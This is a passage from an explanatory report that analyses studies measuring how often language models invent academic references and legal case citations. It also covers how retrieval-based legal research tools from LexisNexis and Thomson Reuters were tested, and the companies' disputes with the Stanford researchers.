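Models also invent a larger share of references when asked for recent work. In Xu and colleagues' study, 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 were false, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. Many of the models had presumably been trained on little or nothing from 2025. Seifi and Seyfi's request for papers from 2020 onwards is therefore harder than a request on the same topics with no date limit, so rates from the two kinds of request cannot be combined in one series.

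### References from memory and references from a list

GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of invented references in Naser's audit, at 11.4%, while the larger GPT-5 had a rate of 50.9% in Xu and colleagues' test. The GPT-5 figure combines a rate of 42.5% without lookup and 59.0% when the researchers turned on online search and step-by-step reasoning through a third-party service. Comparing 11.4% with 42.5% is fairer, and the smaller model's rate is still much lower.

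Xu and colleagues' prompt may explain some of it. The prompt required an exact number of references, prohibited an empty answer, and asked for references that were "realistic and credible". A model that knew only six suitable papers had to invent the other four or break its instructions. The length of the list may matter less than the quota itself, since Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30. (Chen and colleagues did find that longer lists were less accurate.)

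Naser's study design probably explains more, because each model's published rate appears to combine papers recalled from memory with papers picked from a supplied list.

The audit does not give the split, but its design allows an estimate. Each model gave 1,515 answers, of which 303 were controls without citations. Three control answers per topic imply 101 topics. Two versions of the recall prompt, each run three times per topic, make 606 recall answers. In the remaining 606 answers, the model chose references from a list. At five choices each, those answers would contain 3,030 references.

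For GPT-4o-mini, this leaves 4,794 recalled references, or 7.9 per recall prompt. Naser requested eight per prompt, so the estimate seems sound. For GPT-5-mini, it leaves only 525, fewer than one per prompt.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 7,824 | 3,555 |
| Chosen from a list (estimate) | 3,030 | 3,030 |
| Recalled from memory (estimate) | 4,794 | 525 |
| Failed to match a real work | 3,542 | 406 |
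| Failure rate from memory, if every listed choice matched | 74% | 77% |
| Failure rate from memory, if 12% of listed choices failed | 66% | 8% |

The last two rows show that the headline rates don't establish whether GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o-mini at recalling papers. It was far better if 12% of the papers chosen from a list failed to match, but no better if all of them matched. In the latter case, its overall rate is low because it recalled so few papers.

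The failure rate of about 12% for listed choices is inferred from Naser's other rates, which were 55.0% for recalling "seminal" papers, 74.1% for recalling recent ones, and 41.7% overall. The calculation assumes that the two recall requests contributed equally. The 55.0% and 74.1% are therefore plausible as rates for recall alone, but they are not comparable with the overall rates for individual models.

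A paper copied from the list could still fail, because the list prompt asked the models only to select papers and explain why they mattered. A model that copied the title perfectly but left out the authors and year would score 60, which counts as hallucinated at either threshold. GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had more failures than estimated recalled references, so some of the papers they chose from the list probably failed. The share of failed choices may differ between models, so the true figure for GPT-5-mini could be anywhere in a wide range.

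GPT-5-mini wrote much less from memory than the prompt requested. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the model to cite only when confident, but empty or truncated answers would produce the same totals.

### What the rate is a share of

Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist, told *Nature* in September 2025 that GPT does not answer "I don't know" often enough (quoted in UC Irvine, *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*, 2025). In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses, stating that it could not supply reliable details. Of the other 25 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than 3% of the time.

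Opus 4.8 also had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2% of all responses. But a refusal cannot contain an invented reference, so its refusals lower that figure automatically. To find the rate among references that the model did give, divide by the share of prompts that it answered:

10.2 / (100 − 52.1) = 21.3%

Opus 4.8 gave 382 responses, declining in 199 and inventing a reference in 39. It therefore invented references in 10.2% of all responses, and in 21.3% of the 183 responses in which it did not decline. The first rate is useful for predicting how often the model will give a fake reference, and the second for judging a reference it has already written.

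The second rate, 21.3% among answered prompts, is also a test of whether Opus 4.8 declined at the right moments. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, declined almost nothing and invented 18.5% of its references. If Opus 4.8 had the same knowledge and declined mostly when it would otherwise have invented something, its rate should have been well below 18.5%.

For every 100 prompts, Opus 4.6 named about 81 real papers and 19 invented ones. Opus 4.8 named about 38 real papers and 10 invented ones, and declined the other 52. The newer model therefore named about eight fewer invented papers, but also 43 fewer real ones. The comparison is rough because Opus 4.8 gave the fewest responses of any model, the models did not all complete the same passages, and the two may differ in knowledge. Still, it gives little sign that Opus 4.8 was declining the prompts where it would otherwise have invented a paper.

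The rate of invented references also depends on whether repeated references are counted more than once. Microsoft's Copilot gave the librarians in Ettien and colleagues' study 202 citations, of which 84 (42%) were invented. After the researchers removed duplicates, 72 of 99 (73%) were invented. The same step raised ChatGPT's rate from about 70% to 81%. Real references recur more often than invented ones, so counting each reference once raises the rate.

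Topaz and colleagues report a fabrication rate of 35.3% for the five models in their set that were first released in 2026, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. The five are Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Small. Mistral Small invented 71.4% of its references and produced about half of the group's fabricated references. Without it, the rate for the 2026 models would be about 24%. The drop from 55.4% to 35.3% therefore depends on which models were included, and a different choice of small models could have made it larger or removed it.

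### Successive models on the same test

The best evidence of change comes from tests that run an older and a newer model through the same procedure. *Nature* commissioned one for its September 2025 report. Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 open-ended questions from a benchmark on computer-science literature. Without internet access, GPT-5 "fabricated or muddled" half as many citations as GPT-4o but still got 39% wrong, according to the extract on the website Human Progress.

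The 39% figure includes corrupted citations as well as fabricated ones. If GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited about the same number of papers, GPT-4o's error rate would have been near 78%, which is consistent with the lower end of the range from the OpenScholar experiments. It is therefore believable that the error rate halved on a hard test, but it is unclear whether GPT-5 invented fewer papers or described real ones more accurately.

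In one of the two comparisons within a model family in Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, or from 16.7% to 9.3% at the looser threshold. Naser treats this as a large improvement for OpenAI, but that conclusion is uncertain because the audit mixes recalled and listed papers, and most of the fall disappears at the looser threshold.

From Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 48.8% to 56.8% at the stricter threshold and from 19.2% to 22.8% at the looser one. The newer model gave about 900 fewer references in total. At the stricter threshold, the number that failed barely changed, from 3,781 to 3,885, but the number that matched real papers fell from 3,964 to 2,949. Listed choices probably also make up a larger share of Haiku 4.5's references, which should have lowered its rate.

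Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, found that the newer of two small Anthropic models invented references less often. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, invented a reference in 53.5% of responses. Haiku 4.5 did so in 32.7% of responses, or 38.4% of the prompts it answered. Naser tested a different older model, and Topaz and colleagues allowed Haiku 4.5 to decline prompts, which it sometimes did. Together, the two studies suggest that Haiku 4.5 does badly when it has to supply a set number of references and better when it can refuse, but neither study tested that directly.

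OpenAI's main models have the longest series of results on a single test. The final column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often a response named a real paper, gave a working identifier for it and listed its authors correctly.

| Model | Released | Invented reference | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among those real papers | Real paper, identifier and authors all right |
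|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 24.2% | 53.9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 47.1% | 29.8% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 38.1% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 52.3% | 59.7% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 52% |

The fabrication rate fell sharply between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, stayed almost level for a year and a half, then dropped by more than half with GPT-5.5. None of these models declined more than 0.5% of the prompts, so refusals can't account for the drop. The cause could be better training, a larger model or more recent data. Topaz and colleagues note that newer models may do better partly because their training text extends later, and this test can't separate that effect from the other two.

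Comparing models by release date also hides the effect of size. For every developer with models of different sizes in Topaz and colleagues' set, the smallest model identified the fewest real papers. GPT-4o-mini came out two months after GPT-4o but invented references at more than twice the rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, invented 78.6% of its references, considerably more than GPT-3.5 Turbo had two years earlier. Naser found the same ordering by size within the Llama 4 and GPT-5 families, though the mixture of tasks makes the GPT-5 comparison doubtful.

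Whether a model's weights are public seems to matter much less. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, invented 33.6% of its references in Topaz and colleagues' test, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models. In Naser's study, open models averaged 41.3% and closed models 42.3%.

### Real papers with the wrong authors

A model can cite a real paper and still get details of the reference wrong. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and its DOI or PubMed number led to that paper. Among the 7,581 verifiable references, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7% of those that named individual authors. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and made up the rest.

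This test of author names was strict but reasonable. The names a model gave had to match the start of the real list, in order, by surname and first initial. Models could write "et al." after the first author without penalty, so they could have avoided many of these errors by leaving out the later names.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references at nearly the same rate, in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 cited them much more accurately. Sonnet 4.5 listed the right authors for 28.7% of its verifiable references, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. As a result, Sonnet 4.5 got every field right in 19.9% of all its responses and Opus 4.6 in 54.6%, the best result of any model. GPT-5.5 came next with 48.1%.

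Counting only invented papers can also hide progress. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the fabrication rate of OpenAI's models hardly changed, but the estimated share of responses with a real paper, a working identifier and the right authors rose from 14% to 31%. By contrast, GPT-4o named real papers about twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it got so many author lists wrong that the share with all three correct rose by only about one percentage point. GPT-4o may have been citing less famous papers, whose titles it had learned better than their authors.

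Across all 26 models, 14.9% of responses were correct in every field that Topaz and colleagues checked. For the five models from 2026, the figure was 31.8%. Refusals counted as failures in both figures, so those from Opus 4.8 lowered the 2026 figure.

In a smaller test, Seifi and Seyfi also found errors in references to real publications. GPT-5.3 made errors in 69% of its references, including the 27% that it invented. Grok-4 had a similar error rate of 73%, but most of its faulty references were invented. DeepSeek-V3 did much better, inventing 8% of its references and making errors in 23%.

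Identifiers only partly help a reader spot invented references. In Seifi and Seyfi's data, 54.1% of invented references had neither a DOI nor a PubMed number, compared with 26.0% of the others. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 tended to omit the identifier when the paper was not real, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied one for all eight of its invented references. In Linardon and colleagues' reviews, GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs opened an unrelated article.

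## How often chatbots invent case law

The most widely quoted figure for case law is that chatbots hallucinate between 58% and 88% of the time. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) put more than 800,000 questions about US federal cases to four models from 2023, and found a rate of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2. Most of the questions named a real case and asked for a fact about it, so these rates measure wrong answers. They don't measure how often a model drafting a brief will cite a case that does not exist.

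*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) still relies on the range, and *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) cites the 58% figure. An earlier abstract of *Large Legal Fictions* gives a range of 69% to 88%, with GPT-3.5 at the lower end.

### Fourteen questions about a case

Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where trials take place. They wrote fourteen tasks, ranging from saying whether a case exists to stating what it decided. They could check the answers to nine of these tasks against court databases, and the headline rates combine the results from those nine.

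The table gives GPT-4's results. In the first nine rows, the prompt included a few worked examples. The last five rows use a different method, explained below, and only 100 cases per court.

| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18.1% | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| What is its citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
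| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 45.2% | 49.8% | – |
| Give a quotation from it | 85.4% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| Name a case that it cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| In what year did the Court overrule it? | 72.5% | – | – |
| Does it agree with this other case? | 44.9% | – | – |
| What were the facts? | 46% | 75% | 71% |
| How did it reach this court? | 47% | 66% | 73% |
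| What happened to it afterwards? | 8% | 45% | 48% |
| What was the core legal question? | 57% | 81% | 76% |
| What was the central holding? | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Some of the low rates are weak evidence of legal knowledge. GPT-4 always correctly identified which cases came from the Supreme Court, but it could do so from the citation in the prompt, because only Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on the two questions with only two possible answers: whether a court affirmed and whether two cases agree.

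Asking whether a case exists is closest to what the lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT, but every case in this task was real, so a model that always answered "yes" would score perfectly. GPT-3.5 was wrong about only 0.4% of Supreme Court cases when the prompt had no examples. Dahl and colleagues attribute such results partly to the models' tendency to say "yes" about any case, which they confirmed by asking about invented ones. Llama 2 had the opposite fault, and was wrong about practically all 15,000 real cases when its prompt included examples.

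Refusals also distort the rates. Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as "not a hallucination". They report that refusals were generally rare, but they were probably common on the quotation task. For district court opinions, GPT-4's error rate was 0.1% without examples in the prompt and 74.3% with them, while GPT-3.5's rose from 0.0% to 100%. Neither model could have memorised a passage from nearly all of the 5,000 randomly chosen opinions, so both probably refused until the examples led them to answer. Refusals may also explain why GPT-4 appears more accurate on the citations of obscure district court cases than on those of Supreme Court cases.

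### Looking for contradictions

No database records the "central holding" of every case in a form that software can compare with a model's answer. For the last five tasks, Dahl and colleagues therefore asked each question twice, with random sampling switched on, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two of the researchers also judged 100 of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 and 0.77 between GPT-4 and each researcher, and 0.79 between the two researchers.

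The resulting rates can understate or overstate how often a model is wrong. Dahl and colleagues treat them as lower bounds, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. But a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is wrong. If a model answers correctly half the time and makes up a new answer every other time it is asked, three-quarters of its pairs of answers will contradict each other, although only half of its answers are wrong.

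A later check suggests that the answers were as bad as the contradiction rates indicate. For their own benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared 300 of the models' statements of central holdings with Westlaw by hand. They confirmed 42 as correct, which leaves 86% wrong. The contradiction rates for this task average about 83% across all four models and three court levels.

### Famous cases and obscure ones

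Across the tasks with checkable answers, all four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Among the appeals courts, they did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits, which include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, respectively. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Dahl and colleagues had no explanation for this.

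Prominence also affected error rates among Supreme Court cases. The researchers ranked cases by how central they are in the network of citations between opinions. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, the error rate fell steeply only above about the 90th percentile, so these models had mainly learned the landmark decisions. They also made fewer errors on cases from the second half of the twentieth century than on the Court's oldest and newest cases.

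This and some of the wrong names fit the earlier account of recall, in which a model fills in whatever it has not seen often enough. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean. Both were real nineteenth-century justices, so a reader would see nothing odd in the answer.

### False premises and confidence

Someone researching an unfamiliar area of law may ask a question based on a false premise. Dahl and colleagues tested this by asking about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and about the year the Supreme Court overruled cases it had never overruled. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it accepted the premise.

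| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, appeals courts | False overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Llama 2's near-perfect score is misleading. It often rejected the premise by claiming that the case or the judge did not exist, though both were real. The test counted that as a success.

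Dahl and colleagues also tested calibration, or whether a model is more confident when it is right. They drew ten random answers to each question and took the share that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. They then sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and, apart from a small statistical correction, computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = average over the ten groups of |mean confidence − share correct|

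If a model repeats its answer 80% of the time on a group of questions but is right only 50% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.3. The pooled error, which combines these gaps, was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did.

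Asking a model the same question again to see whether its answer changes works fairly well for checking academic references, but it is less reliable for case law because these models repeated many wrong answers. Rescaling the confidence scores afterwards reduced the error, but for Llama 2 this meant giving every answer a low confidence score.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published results from running Dahl and colleagues' tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The newer studies measure other things, so no later figure is comparable to the 58%.

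Liu and colleagues' drafting test of successive ChatGPT models comes closest to counting invented cases in drafts. The rate reached its low of 1.23% in 2024 and was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures can't be compared directly with the 58% reported by Dahl and colleagues, because the same model, GPT-3.5, scored 69% in Dahl's study and about 25% in Liu's. A model drafting a document can choose cases it knows well, whereas Dahl and colleagues chose cases at random from the reporters.

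The drafting rate is based on more than 8,000 citations. It includes some corrupted citations as well as fabricated ones, but excludes real cases cited for points they do not support.

The rise after 2024 is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared GPT-5.1 with the best of the GPT-4o releases (p = 0.001), and the lowest result in a series is usually partly due to luck. Even so, the test shows no sign of steady improvement since 2024.

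Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, without letting them look anything up. They turned 1,000 real US opinions into questions a lawyer might ask, and scored each model on whether it named the same authorities as the court. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an F1 score of 6.80 out of 100.

These scores are a poor measure of how often the models invent cases. A model gets no credit for a real and relevant case that the court did not cite. The researchers also capped answers at 400 tokens, which is too short to list everything a long opinion cites.

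Chen, Yin and Zhou's "misleading answer rate" is the share of low-scoring answers that name a specific case or citation instead of abstaining. It exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models and was 89% for GPT-5-mini. This is not a fabrication rate, which would require separating invented citations from the rest. Reviewers did sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented, garbled, irrelevant and potentially relevant ones, but the paper gives no counts.

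The benchmark's other scores also need careful reading. In one task, models had to identify the real case behind an anonymised set of facts, and 18 of the 21 scored between 34 and 44 out of 100. But naming the wrong case earns 40 points, so those models may have been wrong nearly every time. Models did much better at checking whether a cited case was the right one. In the published example of a wrong citation, however, the question also names the correct case, so a model could answer it without knowing any case law.

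In another experiment, the researchers told three small open models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. Llama 3.1 8B then abstained in 37.3% of its answers, Qwen3-14B in 30.1% and Mistral 7B in only 1.7%. The instruction stopped some false answers, but correct citations stayed near zero for all three models.

Evidence from outside the US also suggests that case law is harder for models than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), annotators checked each law and precedent that models mentioned in exam essays. They marked 66.9% of the precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the laws. These figures include misquotations as well as false names and numbers.

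OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had a higher error rate in that study than the older GPT-4o. With the same style of prompt, 22.8% of o3's mentions were false, compared with 10.2% of GPT-4o's. But o3 made 552 mentions to GPT-4o's 166, so it also gave many more correct ones.

### What a comparable repeat would need

Dahl and colleagues published their questions and the models' raw answers, so a repeat study could build on them. It would need the same tasks and prompts, with and without examples, since the examples changed some results completely. Newer models may have trained on the published answers, so a fresh sample of cases drawn in the same way would be a useful control.

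The cases would also have to predate every model's training cutoff. Otherwise an older model would fail on decisions issued after it was trained, and the newer model would look better than it is. The original samples meet this condition, since they end in 2015 for the Supreme Court and 2019 for the lower courts. A few answers may have changed since then, because courts still overrule old cases.

Researchers should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Otherwise, a new model that declined every hard question would appear to have solved the problem, much as GPT-3.5 appeared to on district court quotations. Researchers could also separate the results for the 2023 models by rescoring their saved answers.

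The existence task should include invented cases alongside real ones. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi and European data protection law, uses similar trap questions, where the correct answer is that the provision does not exist. The database used to check citations must also stay the same or be nearly complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the database's coverage affects the reported hallucination rate.

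Such a repeat would still measure wrong answers about cases that the researchers chose. To find out how often current models put invented cases into a brief, researchers would have to rerun Liu and colleagues' drafting requests and count non-existent cases separately from real cases cited with the wrong name or page.

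## What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Legal publishers responded to invented cases by connecting language models to their databases, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these companies' products and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses.

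### From a question to a cited answer

A RAG system first turns the user's question into a search. One test question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a plane crash. The underlying issue was negligence, but Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in areas such as bankruptcy and patent law. It probably searched for the words of the question without first identifying the legal issue, which a lawyer would have done.

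Retrieval software searches a fixed collection, which may lack the right document or contain a bad one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that when Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his 2023 sanctions order, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text to their databases and turned its citations into links. Both companies removed the text within days. Until then, a tool searching either database could have retrieved passages from the invented opinion.

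Next, the system ranks the documents. Many systems convert the query and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A common measure of closeness between a query q and a document d is

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖),

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. The plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short order contains the word "judge" nine times, so its embedding was probably close to that of the query. Similar wording also led Lexis+ AI from the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, to the unrelated term "moral turpitude". Nor does similarity show whether a later court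 has overruled a decision, or whether the decision applies in the user's jurisdiction.

The model receives passages from the top-ranked documents, and these passages can omit important details. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in tax court. The passage may have omitted the detail that showed the mismatch, or the model may have ignored it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the product lists the documents it retrieved but not the exact text it gave the model.

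The model then writes its answer token by token, as it would without retrieval. The retrieved passages make the right words more likely, but the model can still misread them. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited only describes an announcement by Linden, the game's owner and the defendant. A model can also follow a general rule that appeared often in its training data instead of an exception in the retrieved text.

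Finally, the system attaches citations. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added them after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag, Westlaw's mark for a decision that is no longer good law on some point. In one answer, the tool stated a rule from an overruled Missouri case without a citation. If the researchers are right, the filter removed the citation to the overruled case but left its rule in the answer, which made the error harder to find.

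A database lookup can remove most invented cases at this last step, but it can't detect an irrelevant document or a misread passage. Even a working link is weak evidence that a cited case exists. UNC Law Library reports that both databases have occasionally linked a fake case named in a court opinion to the real case with the same citation.

### Testing three legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI in spring 2024. The Lexis and Westlaw tools search cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only about 90,000 guides and other resources written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval and told it to cite case law and avoid hedging.

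They wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned law that differs between jurisdictions or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

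The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the tests, so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools fail. They reworded a few during testing, but leaving those out barely changed the rates. They entered every question and graded every answer by hand. An additional grader, who had not seen the original grades, gave the same grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

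Grading used two criteria. An answer is correct if it is relevant and contains no false information, even if it covers only part of the question. A correct answer is grounded if its key claims cite sources that apply and support them, misgrounded if the cited sources do not, and ungrounded if it gives no citation. The researchers then sorted the answers into three groups:

- Accurate answers are correct and grounded.
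- Hallucinated answers are incorrect or misgrounded.
- Incomplete answers are refusals, irrelevant replies, or correct answers without citations.

For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It is hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, and incomplete if it cites nothing. This hallucination rate therefore combines fabricated and unsupported citations with false statements that involve no citation.

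GPT-4's rate in the table comes from LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The last column divides the hallucinated share by the share of answers not rated incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
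| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |
| GPT-4, no lookup | – | – | 43% | – |

When Ask Practical Law AI answered a question, it was wrong about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. The two tools appear equally safe across all questions only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave no usable answer. Magesh and colleagues made a similar calculation and found that direct answers from both Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

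Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's were more likely to contain at least one error. If errors were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its error rate from 17% to about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between their error rates.

The sample of 202 questions is also small. A rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so Westlaw's improvement over GPT-4 is much less certain than Lexis+ AI's. The tools may run on different models, so the comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

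### Real cases with the wrong law

Magesh and colleagues print 20 hallucinations from the three tools with explanations, and none includes a nonexistent case. The closest example is a paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which contain no such paragraph. The researchers chose these examples and did not publish a count of invented cases, so the tools' fabrication rate remains unknown. The tools could still invent cases, and the researchers cite a separate report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025.

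Most of the examples are real authorities that the tools misdescribed or misapplied. Westlaw's tool wrote that under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has received back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. The tool also wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law.

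Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. In another answer, it described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, a real case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" test still governs abortion regulations and cited three articles that discuss the end of that test, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

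All of these citations would pass a lookup. A lawyer would have to open *Byrd* and read far enough to learn what the court decided, and might not, since the link works and the case is on the right subject. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

They also judged what had contributed to each hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes.

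| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed most often by retrieving the wrong material. Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful documents but misread them, so a better search engine alone would probably have helped it less. The researchers inferred these causes from the retrieved documents because they could not see the software's internal steps.

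The tools seldom accepted a false premise. One question included the false premise that negligent government action can violate due process rights, and Lexis+ AI corrected it with supporting case law. But GPT-4 also handled such questions well without retrieval, so retrieval may not be the reason. Dahl and colleagues had found that GPT-4 accepted false premises much more often, but they used other questions and an older version of the model.

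### The dispute over the Thomson Reuters product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and compared Lexis+ AI only with Ask Practical Law AI, which answered 18% of the questions accurately. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who managed that product, objects that the company did not build it for research into cases and statutes and designed it to decline questions outside its library. That is a good explanation for its many incomplete answers but a weaker defence of its wrong ones, since the tool should have declined those questions too.

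Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to the Westlaw tool. In LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, says the refusals illustrate the team's main complaint, the lack of transparency and public testing.

Colbert says the company gave the researchers access in the days before publication, while the researchers say it did so afterwards. The researchers began testing the Westlaw tool on May 23, the date on the university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), so the two accounts probably differ by only a few days.

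In the new test, the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). He also encouraged customers to compare the products themselves.

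Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem, as the companies' marketing suggested. They do not claim that their rate applies to everyday use. Everyday questions may well be easier, but Thomson Reuters has not released the data behind its figure, so outsiders can't check it.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a hallucination. Dahn, the executive who said that RAG cuts hallucinations to nearly zero, said in the same remark, quoted by LawSites, that the company no longer often sees "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". The study doesn't refute this narrower claim. But another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are "completely false", and many of the errors the researchers found fit that definition.

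LexisNexis also objected to the definition. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position" and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. He said that the company's promise covers linked citations, and that a missing link means the software could not validate the citation. He added that the company had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests. Magesh and colleagues reply that under such a narrow definition, a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still be "hallucination-free".

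Despite these objections, LexisNexis used the first version of the study in its marketing. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* claimed that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. The later Westlaw result reduced that ratio to about one and a half.

### Newer legal products

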